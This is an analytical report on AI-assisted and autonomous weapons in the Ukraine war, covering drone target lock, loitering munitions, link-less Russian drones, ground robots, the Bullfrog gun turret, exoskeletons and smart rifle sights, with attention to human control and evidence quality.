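A drone can be designed to stop its attack if it loses the link to its operator. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes Blaze, an interceptor that attacks other drones. According to UNIAN, people confirm each engagement, and the interceptor destroys itself if the link breaks. Most designers of strike drones for use against vehicles want the drone to continue its attack, because a weapon that stops whenever it is jammed is of little use at the front.

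### When the operator has marked the target

With target lock, the operator marks an object in the drone's video, and the software tracks it. Terminal guidance then steers the drone into the object. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, Russia and Ukraine have increasingly focused on this use of machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukraine pursued it because drones kept losing their signal before they reached their targets.

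The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes control of a drone for the last 500 metres of an attack. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a test of it in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a small drone by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

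Professor searched, identified the car and selected it, and the software flew the drone for the last part of the flight. Under the US definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. The test is good evidence that the lock works on a moving car, but the company chose the conditions and the drone carried no explosive. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. The company claims that the drone is hard to jam and that its safeguards prevent it from attacking anything a person has not selected.

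There are also two accounts of target lock in combat, possibly of the same strike. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a soldier from Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex says his unit could not have hit a particular tank without the extra guidance. McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, describes a strike in November 2025 in which a drone lost its link but still hit a tank that a person had selected. These accounts support the claim that target lock can rescue an attack from jamming, but one or two strikes are too few to show how often it does.

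The software is also spreading easily. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, describes standalone programs that companies can integrate into many kinds of drone. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian firm Buntar Aerospace, says the final target lock and guidance are relatively easy to automate, according to UNIAN. Two drones that look the same may therefore differ in whether the operator or software controls the last half kilometre.

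How much the person gives up depends on when the link fails. Take a drone that flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from the target:

500 m ÷ 25 m/s = 20 s

Nobody can cancel the strike during the 20 seconds after the link fails. In that time, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres, which may take it from an empty field into a village, and the drone stays locked on to it. Somebody walking towards a parked target covers about 30 metres. If the link fails 50 metres from the target, two seconds remain, and even an operator with perfect video could hardly have stopped the attack.

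Software can also lose the object it was following. If smoke hides a marked truck and a similar one emerges, the software may lock onto the second truck. No one chose that truck, and the operator cannot see the mistake while the link is down. The drone would still be semi-autonomous under the US definition, which depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage.

People disagree about how target lock affects human control. One view is that it carries out a human choice. A gunner cannot call back a fired artillery shell either, and the shell does not follow a moving target, whereas the drone follows the object a person picked. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the human decides how to use the tool.

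On the other reading, the lock removes the last chance to reverse the choice. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026), points out that a human pilot can hesitate or decide differently at the last moment, even from far away. He was warning generally about removing people from decisions about using weapons, but his point applies to a locked drone as soon as its link fails.

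If jamming cuts an ordinary drone's link, its pilot cannot reverse anything either, but the drone will probably crash or miss. With the lock, it will probably hit, and nobody will be watching. While the link still works, the lock need not remove any control, provided the designers let the pilot break it. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* describes a test in which a drone spared a white Lada from two metres away, so a very late abort is possible in at least some conditions. The second reading is therefore most convincing when the link fails early and the target is moving among civilians. The first seems closer to the truth for a tank in an open field, where little is likely to change in 20 seconds.

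### When the drone searches an area

An operator can also give a drone an area to search and a type of object to look for, instead of marking one vehicle. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) says that an operator guides the drone to the area where the target should be, and if the link has failed, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. He warns that an error during a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Another expert in the same article says that AI cannot yet choose between targets as an operator would, and only heads for the object that best matches a stored image.

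The Hornet may work this way. There is good evidence that Ukraine uses it on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much the drone decides. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that a defence source confirmed the use of more than 10,000 over three months, or about 110 a day.

Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Euromaidan Press writes that an operator approves the targets the Hornet proposes. Zhluktenko describes the Hornet as a drone with target lock and says all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable extent. Modern Ghana's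 *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says the precise role of AI in the drone is very difficult to know.

These accounts could all be accurate for different missions or software versions. Under the US definitions, the Hornet is semi-autonomous only on missions where an operator approves the particular truck. The same drone could become an autonomous weapon in flight if it lost Starlink before anyone had approved a target and its settings allowed it to continue. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the cameras can acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres on average, and from there the dive looks the same on video whether an operator or the drone chose the target.

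The approval step matters so much because of false alarms. In the earlier road example, ten of 1,000 vehicles were real targets. The software found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other vehicles, which gave nine true detections and about 20 false ones. If an operator checks all 29, approves every real target and wrongly approves one in ten of the false detections, the drones make nine correct attacks and about two wrong ones. With no operator, and enough drones to attack every detection, there are about 20 wrong attacks. Looking at each object for longer may not help much, because a civilian lorry that resembles a military one in the first frame of the video will probably resemble it in the next fifty.

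If the same software is used where 500 of 1,000 objects are real targets, it makes 450 true detections and 10 false ones. About 98 per cent of its detections are then correct, compared with 31 per cent in the previous example. The officer who picks the area therefore greatly influences the error rate before the drone takes off. A maker's claim that its software is "98 per cent accurate" means little unless the maker also states where that figure held.

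A military airfield is close to the best case for a drone finishing an attack without its operator, because people can choose the base and route beforehand and large parked aircraft are hard to mistake for anything else. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones towards Russian air bases in trucks and reported that they hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine also said the drones used AI, according to the headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*. UNIAN reports that when some of the drones lost their signal, software kept them on the planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. But this account comes from Ukraine, which carried out the attack, and outsiders cannot tell from it how many of the hits depended on the software.

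### When nobody can reach the drone after launch

If a drone has no radio link, the human role ends at take-off. Claims that Russia flies such drones rest mostly on wreckage examined by Ukrainian specialists, and single components can be misleading. A missing antenna shows that nobody could steer the drone by radio, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that it could have been following a programmed route. An AI computer doesn't prove that a drone operated without human control either. UNITED24 Media reported on a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, that carried both an AI module and a radio modem that let operators control it manually from up to 150 kilometres away. To conclude that a drone selects its own targets, investigators need to know what its software does.

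Ukraine's military intelligence agency says that the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, uses an Nvidia minicomputer to fly and select targets autonomously, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe considers the V2U fully autonomous and adds that variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. The missing hardware is fairly strong evidence that nobody controlled those variants in flight, but the claim about target selection relies on Ukrainian analysis of the software.

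Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on radio technology, later found a similar arrangement in a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes a post in which he wrote that the drone had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He warned that drone detectors would no longer protect people, since many work by picking up radio signals and this drone sent none.

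On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The fullest account is Kramer's New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly there, and that its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once the drone was near the station.

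The physical evidence in this case is unusually good. Some of the drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials showed two of them to Times reporters. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules inside were its Jetson Orin minicomputers, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It notes that the newspaper did not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

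The claim that the drone selected its own target depends on its software. Ukrainian officials said that the computer was unencrypted, so their experts could read its terrain images and code, and that the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. No outside group appears to have published its own analysis of the code. The crash itself doesn't settle whether the drone selected its target, since a drone that hit a wall could have been aiming at a tank, a pump or a set of coordinates. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Rzeczpospolita reported that her assessment applies only if the findings are confirmed.

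Even if the Ukrainian account is right, "guided entirely by AI" may overstate the drone's autonomy. McAuliffe describes it as partially autonomous, because people picked the general target area. People sent the armed drone to a petrol station in a city, but whether they also selected the target depends on what the target was. If it was the station, people selected it and the software chose only the point of impact, as some guided missiles do. If it was any propane tank the camera found near the station, the software selected it, and the drone meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. One way to tell would be to check in the code whether the drone would have attacked a tank in a neighbouring yard.

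Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Residents have since hung plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras, according to the Slovenian report that quotes Reisner.

The evidence on Russia's larger Geran drones, which derive from the Shahed, is more mixed. Russia already uses AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage over* (2026). OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones are fully autonomous and others combine remote and automatic control. McAuliffe says that on some Gerans the onboard computer directs the end of the flight after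 a person selects the target, which amounts to target lock.

Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov makes a stronger claim about a Shahed variant called the MS001, describing it in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* as a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". This is the assessment of an officer on the opposing side, and the Shahed with the radio modem is a reason to treat it with caution.

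Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the armed forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August 2026, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from the attacks there. McAuliffe writes that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone it used in Crimea. Fedorov's official account is better evidence than a rumour, but he did not publish a software analysis like the one Ukraine says it has for Zaporizhzhia.

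### How often the drones hit the wrong thing

Public reporting on the TFL-1, the Hornet, the V2U and the AI-equipped Molniya includes no independently measured hit or error rates. Azhnyuk, a manufacturer, boasted to NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Ukraine's defence ministry announced that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's engagement cycle. In UNIAN's account, that figure describes how much of the work the software does, so it does not show how often the interceptor hits its target.

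Lee's assessment is more independent, but he gives no rate. According to OBOZ.UA, he said that the recognition software in Russian drones often produces a significant number of false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has also said that AI can make mistakes.

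The Kyiv Independent's October 2025 article judged full autonomy well out of reach, partly because a small drone cannot carry enough computing power to make life-or-death decisions. Less than a year later, investigators described drones that apparently selected targets with a cheap minicomputer. The article was too pessimistic about whether an army would try this, but its technical point still partly holds, because recognising the shape of a propane tank takes far less computing than working out who is standing next to it.

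Combat videos cannot fill the gap. Armies choose which strikes to publish, and they have little reason to show a drone that hit a barn instead of its target. If the video link fails 500 metres from the target, there is also no footage of the software working alone, and its error rate matters most on those flights.

A useful trial would count every launch, including drones that never arrived, and record whether each drone hit the object the operator had marked or, if it searches for its own target, a real target of the right type. The trial would also need to be large. If drones made 100 test flights without hitting a wrong object, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, because a drone with that rate would complete 100 flights without an error about one time in twenty. At 10,000 launches in three months, a 3 per cent error rate would mean 300 wrong strikes, though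 nobody has shown that the Hornet errs that often.

### The "Terminator mode" claim

A June 2026 report claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. This claim has less evidence behind it than others from the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed soldiers, with no person involved in the final decision.

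Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and officially it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy may have first-hand knowledge, but developers also have a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced technology. McAuliffe also questions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, which seem to concern the same test. Some accounts say the drones were pre-programmed, so they may not have selected their own targets.

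According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded that the attack must have shown that drones are more effective militarily with humans in the loop. Without published results, that conclusion is as hard to check as the original claim.

To verify the claim, an investigator would need the software and mission settings, which would show whether the drones could search for people or only fly to stored positions. The unit's records would have to show who switched on the mode, when, and whether the link was off. Video from a separate drone could show the ten drones turning towards soldiers whose positions nobody had known at launch. Russian casualty records or witnesses could confirm that people died at that place and time. Footage of bodies taken afterwards by a piloted drone would be weak evidence, because artillery or an ordinary drone might have killed the soldiers.

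The alleged design would have destroyed or prevented much of this evidence. A drone that cuts its link sends back no video and leaves no record of an operator's commands, and its explosion is likely to wreck any memory on board. Small Wars Journal warns that this lack of logs and video makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered unexploded drones and a computer they could read. If a comparable record from Chasiv Yar exists, the developer or the Ukrainian military most likely has it.

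## Ground robots, humanoid robots and powered exoskeletons

Ground robots depend on their operators for longer than strike drones do. A strike drone that loses its link may need software to fly only the last few hundred metres through open air, while a ground robot may have to cross 20 kilometres of mud, craters and mines. Ukraine now sends its ground robots on tens of thousands of missions a month, mostly to carry supplies, and people still make nearly all the important decisions.

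### Why driving is harder than flying

A drone flying at 100 metres meets almost no obstacles, but a ground robot has to judge every metre of terrain ahead, and its low camera gives it a poor view. From a camera one metre above the ground, a ditch one metre wide and ten metres ahead spans about half a degree, roughly the apparent width of the full Moon. The same ditch looks more than twice as large to a drone 50 metres overhead. Grass makes the task harder because it looks much the same over firm ground as over a crater.

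Human drivers struggle with these pictures too. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the retired US Marine Jorge Rivero describes spending almost 40 minutes driving a Talon bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of the robot's four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to compare the pictures while his team waited in the open. The link also failed regularly behind buildings and in ditches. The team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand.

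Ukraine's crews face the same problem over much longer distances. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that Russian drones watch. Crews switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Starlink often cannot carry continuous video from an armed robot, even without jamming.

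The robots' typical top speed is 15 kilometres an hour, so a 20-kilometre route takes at least 80 minutes. In practice they can be far slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away and bring him back, an average of two kilometres an hour. A Russian drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived.

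Delay matters as well as distance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, names latency and jamming as major difficulties. If commands and video together lag by half a second, a robot at full speed travels about two metres before it can respond to what its driver sees. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) says that land drones are harder to jam than aerial ones. Even if that is true, losing the link is worse for a ground robot. A drone above a field can usually fly on, but a ground robot that keeps driving may end up in a crater, and one that stops may sit on an exposed road until an enemy drone finds it.

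Nearby people pose a harder problem. A robot in a village may pass residents sheltering in a doorway or an enemy soldier trying to surrender. A supply robot only has to avoid running them over, but an armed robot that chose its own targets would have to distinguish them from fighters at ground level, where walls often hide people's hands.

Most ground robots described as autonomous therefore have only limited autonomy. Bidochko writes that they follow preset routes or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. She also cites the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1 per cent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. His estimate is rough and depends on how he defines autonomy. Developers are now working on navigation without satellite signals, hazard recognition, and software that lets a robot continue or return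 when its link fails.

### What ground robots have done in combat

Bidochko counts more than 100,000 frontline ground-robot missions by 20 August 2026, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone. Few of these missions involve shooting. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations and 2 per cent are combat. At the same share across the whole army, around 500 of August's missions would have been combat, though other units may use their robots differently.

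The robots often don't come back. One brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025, according to the head of the manufacturer Tencore. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that the roads to the city of Kostyantynivka are littered with wrecked supply robots. Units accept such losses because they would otherwise have to send people. In one case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him out, on a journey of 64 kilometres.

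How many lives this saves is uncertain. The Modern War Institute article says, citing Ukraine's General Staff, that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko attributes what looks like the same figure to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated how much systematic use could reduce casualties in the units that robots support. Ukrainian industry delivered only 2,000 ground robots in 2024, against 15,000 in 2025, so the figure is probably a forecast rather than a measurement.

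Armed robots have a shorter record. In December 2024, Ukrainian units attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones, the Institute for the Study of War reported at the time. The Ukrainian army says that in 2025 a single robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, held a road junction for 45 days. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), drones overhead spotted Russian movement and sent targeting data to a remote operator. Kirichenko adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Even by the army's account, the robot replaced the soldiers at the gun, but others still had to watch, make decisions and keep it running.

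In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, robots and drones had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without infantry. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, later said the operation had taken place the previous summer, according to Antena 3's *Pentru prima dată de la începutul războiului, Ucraina atacă Rusia cu roboți*. RAND's commentary on the announcement, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), advised in its headline against worrying about "real-life Terminators" yet. Taking prisoners requires recognising a surrender, one of the hardest judgments to give to software.

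Some newer weapons do use AI for targeting. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and engaged targets. Its machine gun was on a remotely operated mount and had what Bidochko calls an "AI-assisted targeting system". That suggests software helped to aim while a person fired, but she does not say who approved the shots.

Larger attacks remain difficult. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the assault. The robots are slow targets on open ground, and each needs a working link. Bidochko argues that assaults will require more robust communications and more autonomy, but that robots are already suited to known routes and limited tasks such as minelaying. CEPA reports that armed robots also help with supply by shooting Russian drones waiting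 in ambush beside the roads.

Russia uses ground robots too. Bidochko cites at least 32 documented models, at least 20 of them confirmed in combat, but says that Russia runs far fewer ground missions than Ukraine. Another Lowy Institute article describes a sharp rise in Russian use during the 2025 winter.

### Robots with legs

Legged robots could solve part of the terrain problem because they can climb stairs or cross rubble that would stop wheeled ones. Armies have so far mostly tested four-legged robots or used them for patrols and reconnaissance. Chinese troops displayed one with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and the US Army tested one with a gun turret against drones in Saudi Arabia the same year. Neither event showed how such a robot would perform under fire, or that its software could be trusted to choose a target.

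Humanoid robots have done less. The American company Foundation sent the first units of its Phantom MK-1 to Ukraine for tests, according to a March 2026 report in Time that Antena 3 cites. The developers hope to send robots into battle in place of people and to adapt them to almost any firearm. A human shape makes some sense for this because weapons, doors and vehicles are built for human hands and legs.

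A two-legged robot, however, must keep balancing and falls over if its power or software fails, whereas a tracked robot can stand still with its motors off. Wheels are simpler and cheaper for carrying ammunition along a known route. The shipment to Ukraine shows only that somebody is testing humanoids there.

### Bullfrog's aim and its operator's approval

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount from the American company Allen Control Systems, to defend against drones. It holds an ordinary M240 machine gun. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) describes company footage in which the gun turns towards a drone, adjusts slightly and fires without a soldier's finger on the trigger. The footage cannot show whether someone elsewhere pressed a button to fire it.

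Automatic aiming is useful because a small drone is very hard to hit with a gun aimed by hand. A machine-gun bullet takes about a second to travel 600 metres, so if a drone is crossing at 25 metres a second, the gun has to point about 25 metres ahead of it. At that range, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree misses by about a metre. Software can measure the drone's path from camera images, predict where it will be and correct the aim continuously. It can do this without deciding whether the drone should be shot at.

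TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* reports that Bullfrog finds, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator for approval. An earlier article by Mathews (2025) describes the same arrangement, with software that aims "so a human can shoot". If the operator must select every target this way, Bullfrog is a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definitions. Allen Control Systems nevertheless calls it an "autonomous weapon system" in its announcement, and JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* uses it as an example of fielded weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. That classification looks wrong given the maker's own description of the approval step.

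The approval step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. TechSpot writes that a person authorises each shot, but the gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, about 14 a second, so one approval must cover at least a burst. If a friendly helicopter then passes behind the drone, its safety depends on whether the operator can stop the burst in time. The company also told reporters that "robust software protections" prevent fully autonomous engagement. If the barrier is software, a different setting or a later version might remove it.

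Short engagement times will create pressure to stop requiring an operator to approve each target. A drone flying at 40 metres a second straight at Bullfrog, an autonomous M240 machine-gun turret, crosses the gun's 800-metre effective range in 20 seconds. If an operator needs four seconds to look at a target and approve it, approving five drones that arrive together takes the whole 20 seconds. The Marines plan to fit Bullfrog to L-MADIS, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a pair of light vehicles, one for command and the other for electronic warfare. Jamming would stop some drones first, and Eric B, in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, presents the gun as the layer behind it. The gun would still face drones that need no radio link, because jamming would not stop them.

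An automatic mode that let Bullfrog fire only at drones might fit the US exemption for weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack. But the exemption excludes people as targets, and company footage shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company confirms that Bullfrog can identify and target people but says it cannot engage them without human oversight. The same camera, motors and gun can be used against drones or people, so the software and soldiers' orders determine which Bullfrog engages.

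Manufacturers are already combining such guns with self-driving vehicles. Allen Control Systems has demonstrated Bullfrog on ULTRA, a buggy that plans its own route and can travel at 56 kilometres an hour, according to Indian Defense News' *Robotic ULTRA UGV With Bullfrog Turret Showcases Future of Counter-Drone Warfare* (2026). The vehicle can drive itself and the gun can aim itself, while a distant operator can still approve each target if the link works. The Marine Corps deal is a prototype contract worth $6.2 million, though the company says the US Army and Navy already use Bullfrog.

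### How a powered exoskeleton works

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors that add force to the wearer's movements. Sensors at the joints measure their angle and speed, and motion sensors measure the body's tilt and acceleration. Software compares these readings with patterns of movement to estimate what the wearer is trying to do, such as climb a step. It then calculates how much torque (turning force) to add, and a motor delivers it through a rigid frame or a cable. The sensors measure the resulting movement and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times a second.

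Torque is measured in newton-metres. Holding up a 10-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre bar takes about 100 of them. Suppose a soldier's knee needs 100 newton-metres to push him up a step, and the exoskeleton provides 30 per cent assistance:

Motor: 0.30 × 100 = 30 newton-metres

Muscles: 100 − 30 = 70 newton-metres

If the software overestimates the torque needed at 150 newton-metres, the motor adds 45 and the muscles supply 55. The push is stronger than expected, but in the right direction. An error in direction is worse. If the soldier is bending his knee to lift his foot over a root, which takes 20 newton-metres, and the software classifies the movement as straightening, the motor applies 30 in the wrong direction. His muscles must then supply 50, two and a half times as much as without the machine. If he cannot react quickly enough, his foot catches the root.

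Help that comes late can also turn into a hindrance. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose the torque the knee needs rises and falls as a smooth wave that peaks at 100 newton-metres in each direction and repeats every second. The motor supplies the same wave at 30 per cent of the size, but with a delay. The muscles' peak effort is then:

√(100² + 30² − 2 × 100 × 30 × cos φ), where φ = 360° × delay in seconds

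| Delay | Muscles' peak effort |
|---|---|
| None | 70 newton-metres |
| 0.1 seconds | 78 newton-metres |
| 0.2 seconds | 95 newton-metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 104 newton-metres |

If an exoskeleton's motor responds a fifth of a second late, most of its help is wasted, and at a quarter of a second the soldier works harder than he would without a motor. These figures assume that movement follows a smooth wave. Real steps are less regular, but delay causes the same problem. During a march, software can avoid much of the delay by predicting each step from the last. It cannot do this when a soldier trips or dives for cover, because those movements do not follow a repeating pattern. Exoskeletons therefore suit marching and lifting better than close combat.

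### From TALOS to a consumer product

In 2013, the US Special Operations Command began a much more ambitious project, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), which was meant to combine full-body armour, powered limbs, sensors and a display. The command ended the project in 2019 without producing a suit fit for combat, although it kept some of the components.

Power was one of the basic difficulties. A full suit that uses 500 watts for 12 hours needs 6 kilowatt-hours of energy. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries alone weigh 30 kilograms, and the motors have to work harder to carry them. Later projects mostly assist one part of the body and leave out the armour.

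One such design, described in Scientific American's *An Innovative Robotic Exosuit Boosts both Walking and Running*, weighs about five kilograms. Motors on the lower back pull cables attached to wraps around the thighs. In laboratory tests published in *Science* in 2019, the suit reduced the energy used in walking by about 9 per cent and in running by about 4 per cent, compared with wearing no suit.

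In Ukraine's best-known exoskeleton trial, the 7th Rapid Reaction Corps gave the devices to gunners near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The corps says they reduce physical strain "by up to 30%", according to Ukrinform's *First in Defense Forces*, while Popular Science's *Ukraine's military brings exoskeletons to the front line* reports the claim as 30 per cent less load on the leg muscles. Neither figure means that a soldier uses 30 per cent less energy. If the hips did 40 per cent of the legs' work and the motors supplied 30 per cent of the hips' share, the legs would do 12 per cent less work, before counting the effort of carrying the device. The gunner's arms and back would also still have to hold the shell.

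Each gunner carries 15 to 30 shells of about 50 kilograms a day, or 750 to 1,500 kilograms in total. A colonel in the corps says that tests showed less fatigue and faster work, but he gave no comparison with soldiers who did the same work without the exoskeleton. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Testing Exoskeletons* gives the device's top speed as 12 miles an hour and its range on one battery charge as 10 miles. Popular Science relays a claim that wearers could run at that speed for up to 10 miles, which is much less plausible because they would finish in 50 minutes, only about six minutes slower than the best runners in the world.

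Officials in the Ukrainian video say that the device comes from Hypershell, whose consumer models start at $800. The company did not deny this, but told Popular Science that it does not sell its products for military use or support such use. The device's software adjusts the assistance to the wearer's movements and offers ten modes. A press officer for the corps said that soldiers can use the device without the phone app.

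Other projects use no software. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new exoskeleton has no electronics, no power supply* describes the Gyurza-1, a mechanical frame for carrying up to 70 kilograms. The U.S. Army Medical Research & Development Command's *New Exoskeleton Designed to Facilitate the Self-Evacuation of Wounded Soldiers* describes IBEX, an American medical design that stabilises a soldier's broken lower leg and bears his weight so that he can walk away when nobody can come for him.

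Militarnyi's *German Army to Adopt Exoskeletons* (2026) cites a German tender for up to 2,000 devices that support the lower back and up to 500 for the shoulders, neck and arms. German engineers had tried prototypes while setting up a fuel depot in 2023. This would be the largest purchase among the projects below, but a tender does not mean that soldiers have received the devices.

| Project | Purpose | Status by early December 2026 |
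|---|---|---|
| US TALOS | Armoured, powered combat suit | Ended without a combat-ready suit |
| US SABER | Soft suit that eases the back during lifting | Army tests; not standard equipment, according to Geekweek's *Ukraińscy żołnierze mają egzoszkielety i używają ich na froncie* |
| US ONYX | Powered support for the legs | Developed by Lockheed Martin; not standard equipment |
| Ukrainian gunners' device | Powered support at the hips | Test samples at combat positions |
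| Gyurza-1, Ukraine | Unpowered frame for heavy loads | Under test |
| German purchase | Support for back, shoulders, neck and arms | Tender published |
| Edgerun | Hip device that assists walking | Close to sales to Ukraine and the US, its chief executive told Ruitenberg |
| Russian devices | Loading artillery; unpowered frame for special forces | Tests and development |
| Chinese devices | Carrying supplies | State media have shown border troops wearing them |

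Ukraine's sample exoskeletons have reached the front, but none of these devices has become standard combat equipment. The Russian and Chinese reports contain even less evidence about performance, since a video of a soldier lifting a crate doesn't show how tired he would have been without the exoskeleton.

### Sights and headsets come closer to the trigger

An exoskeleton's software controls when and how hard the device pushes the wearer's hips, but the wearer still decides where to walk and whom to shoot. The claim that soldiers are handing their decisions to machines therefore doesn't fit exoskeletons well. The worst likely result of a software error is a fall or an injury.

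A computer-assisted rifle sight can control when the rifle fires. With SMASH, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, the soldier marks a target in the sight and holds the trigger down, and the rifle fires only when the sight calculates that the bullet will hit. The British and US armies have both bought it, mainly to shoot down small drones. The soldier chooses the target and can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger, but the software times it. US policy allows this in semi-autonomous weapons. The risk is that the scene changes before the rifle fires. For example, if a bystander steps behind the target, the sight may still calculate a hit, and the soldier has only a fraction of a second to release the trigger.

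Headsets can affect a soldier's choice of whom to shoot. The US Army spent years on IVAS, Microsoft goggles that could overlay maps, thermal images and other soldiers' positions on the wearer's view. Test soldiers complained of nausea and headaches. Anduril took over the programme in 2025, and later that year the Army was still paying for prototypes of a successor. Such a display could also draw a red box around a suspected enemy, based on a camera's classifier or a drone's report, and the soldier would see it before pulling the trigger.

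That box may be wrong in ways the soldier cannot see, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the error more dangerous. Suppose a drone spots a gunman entering a house, and the headset marks the house as a threat two minutes later. Walking at 1.5 metres a second, the gunman could by then be 180 metres away. A soldier who sees movement at the window needs to know how old the sighting is before treating whoever is there as the gunman.

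## How one operator supervises many machines

An operator who steers a drone by hand has to watch its video constantly, so a second drone needs a second operator. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that American drones still need at least one trained operator each for all but the most basic tasks. Ukrainian units also fly one drone at a time, and Defense One (2026) reports that many commanders cannot spare the troops for this.

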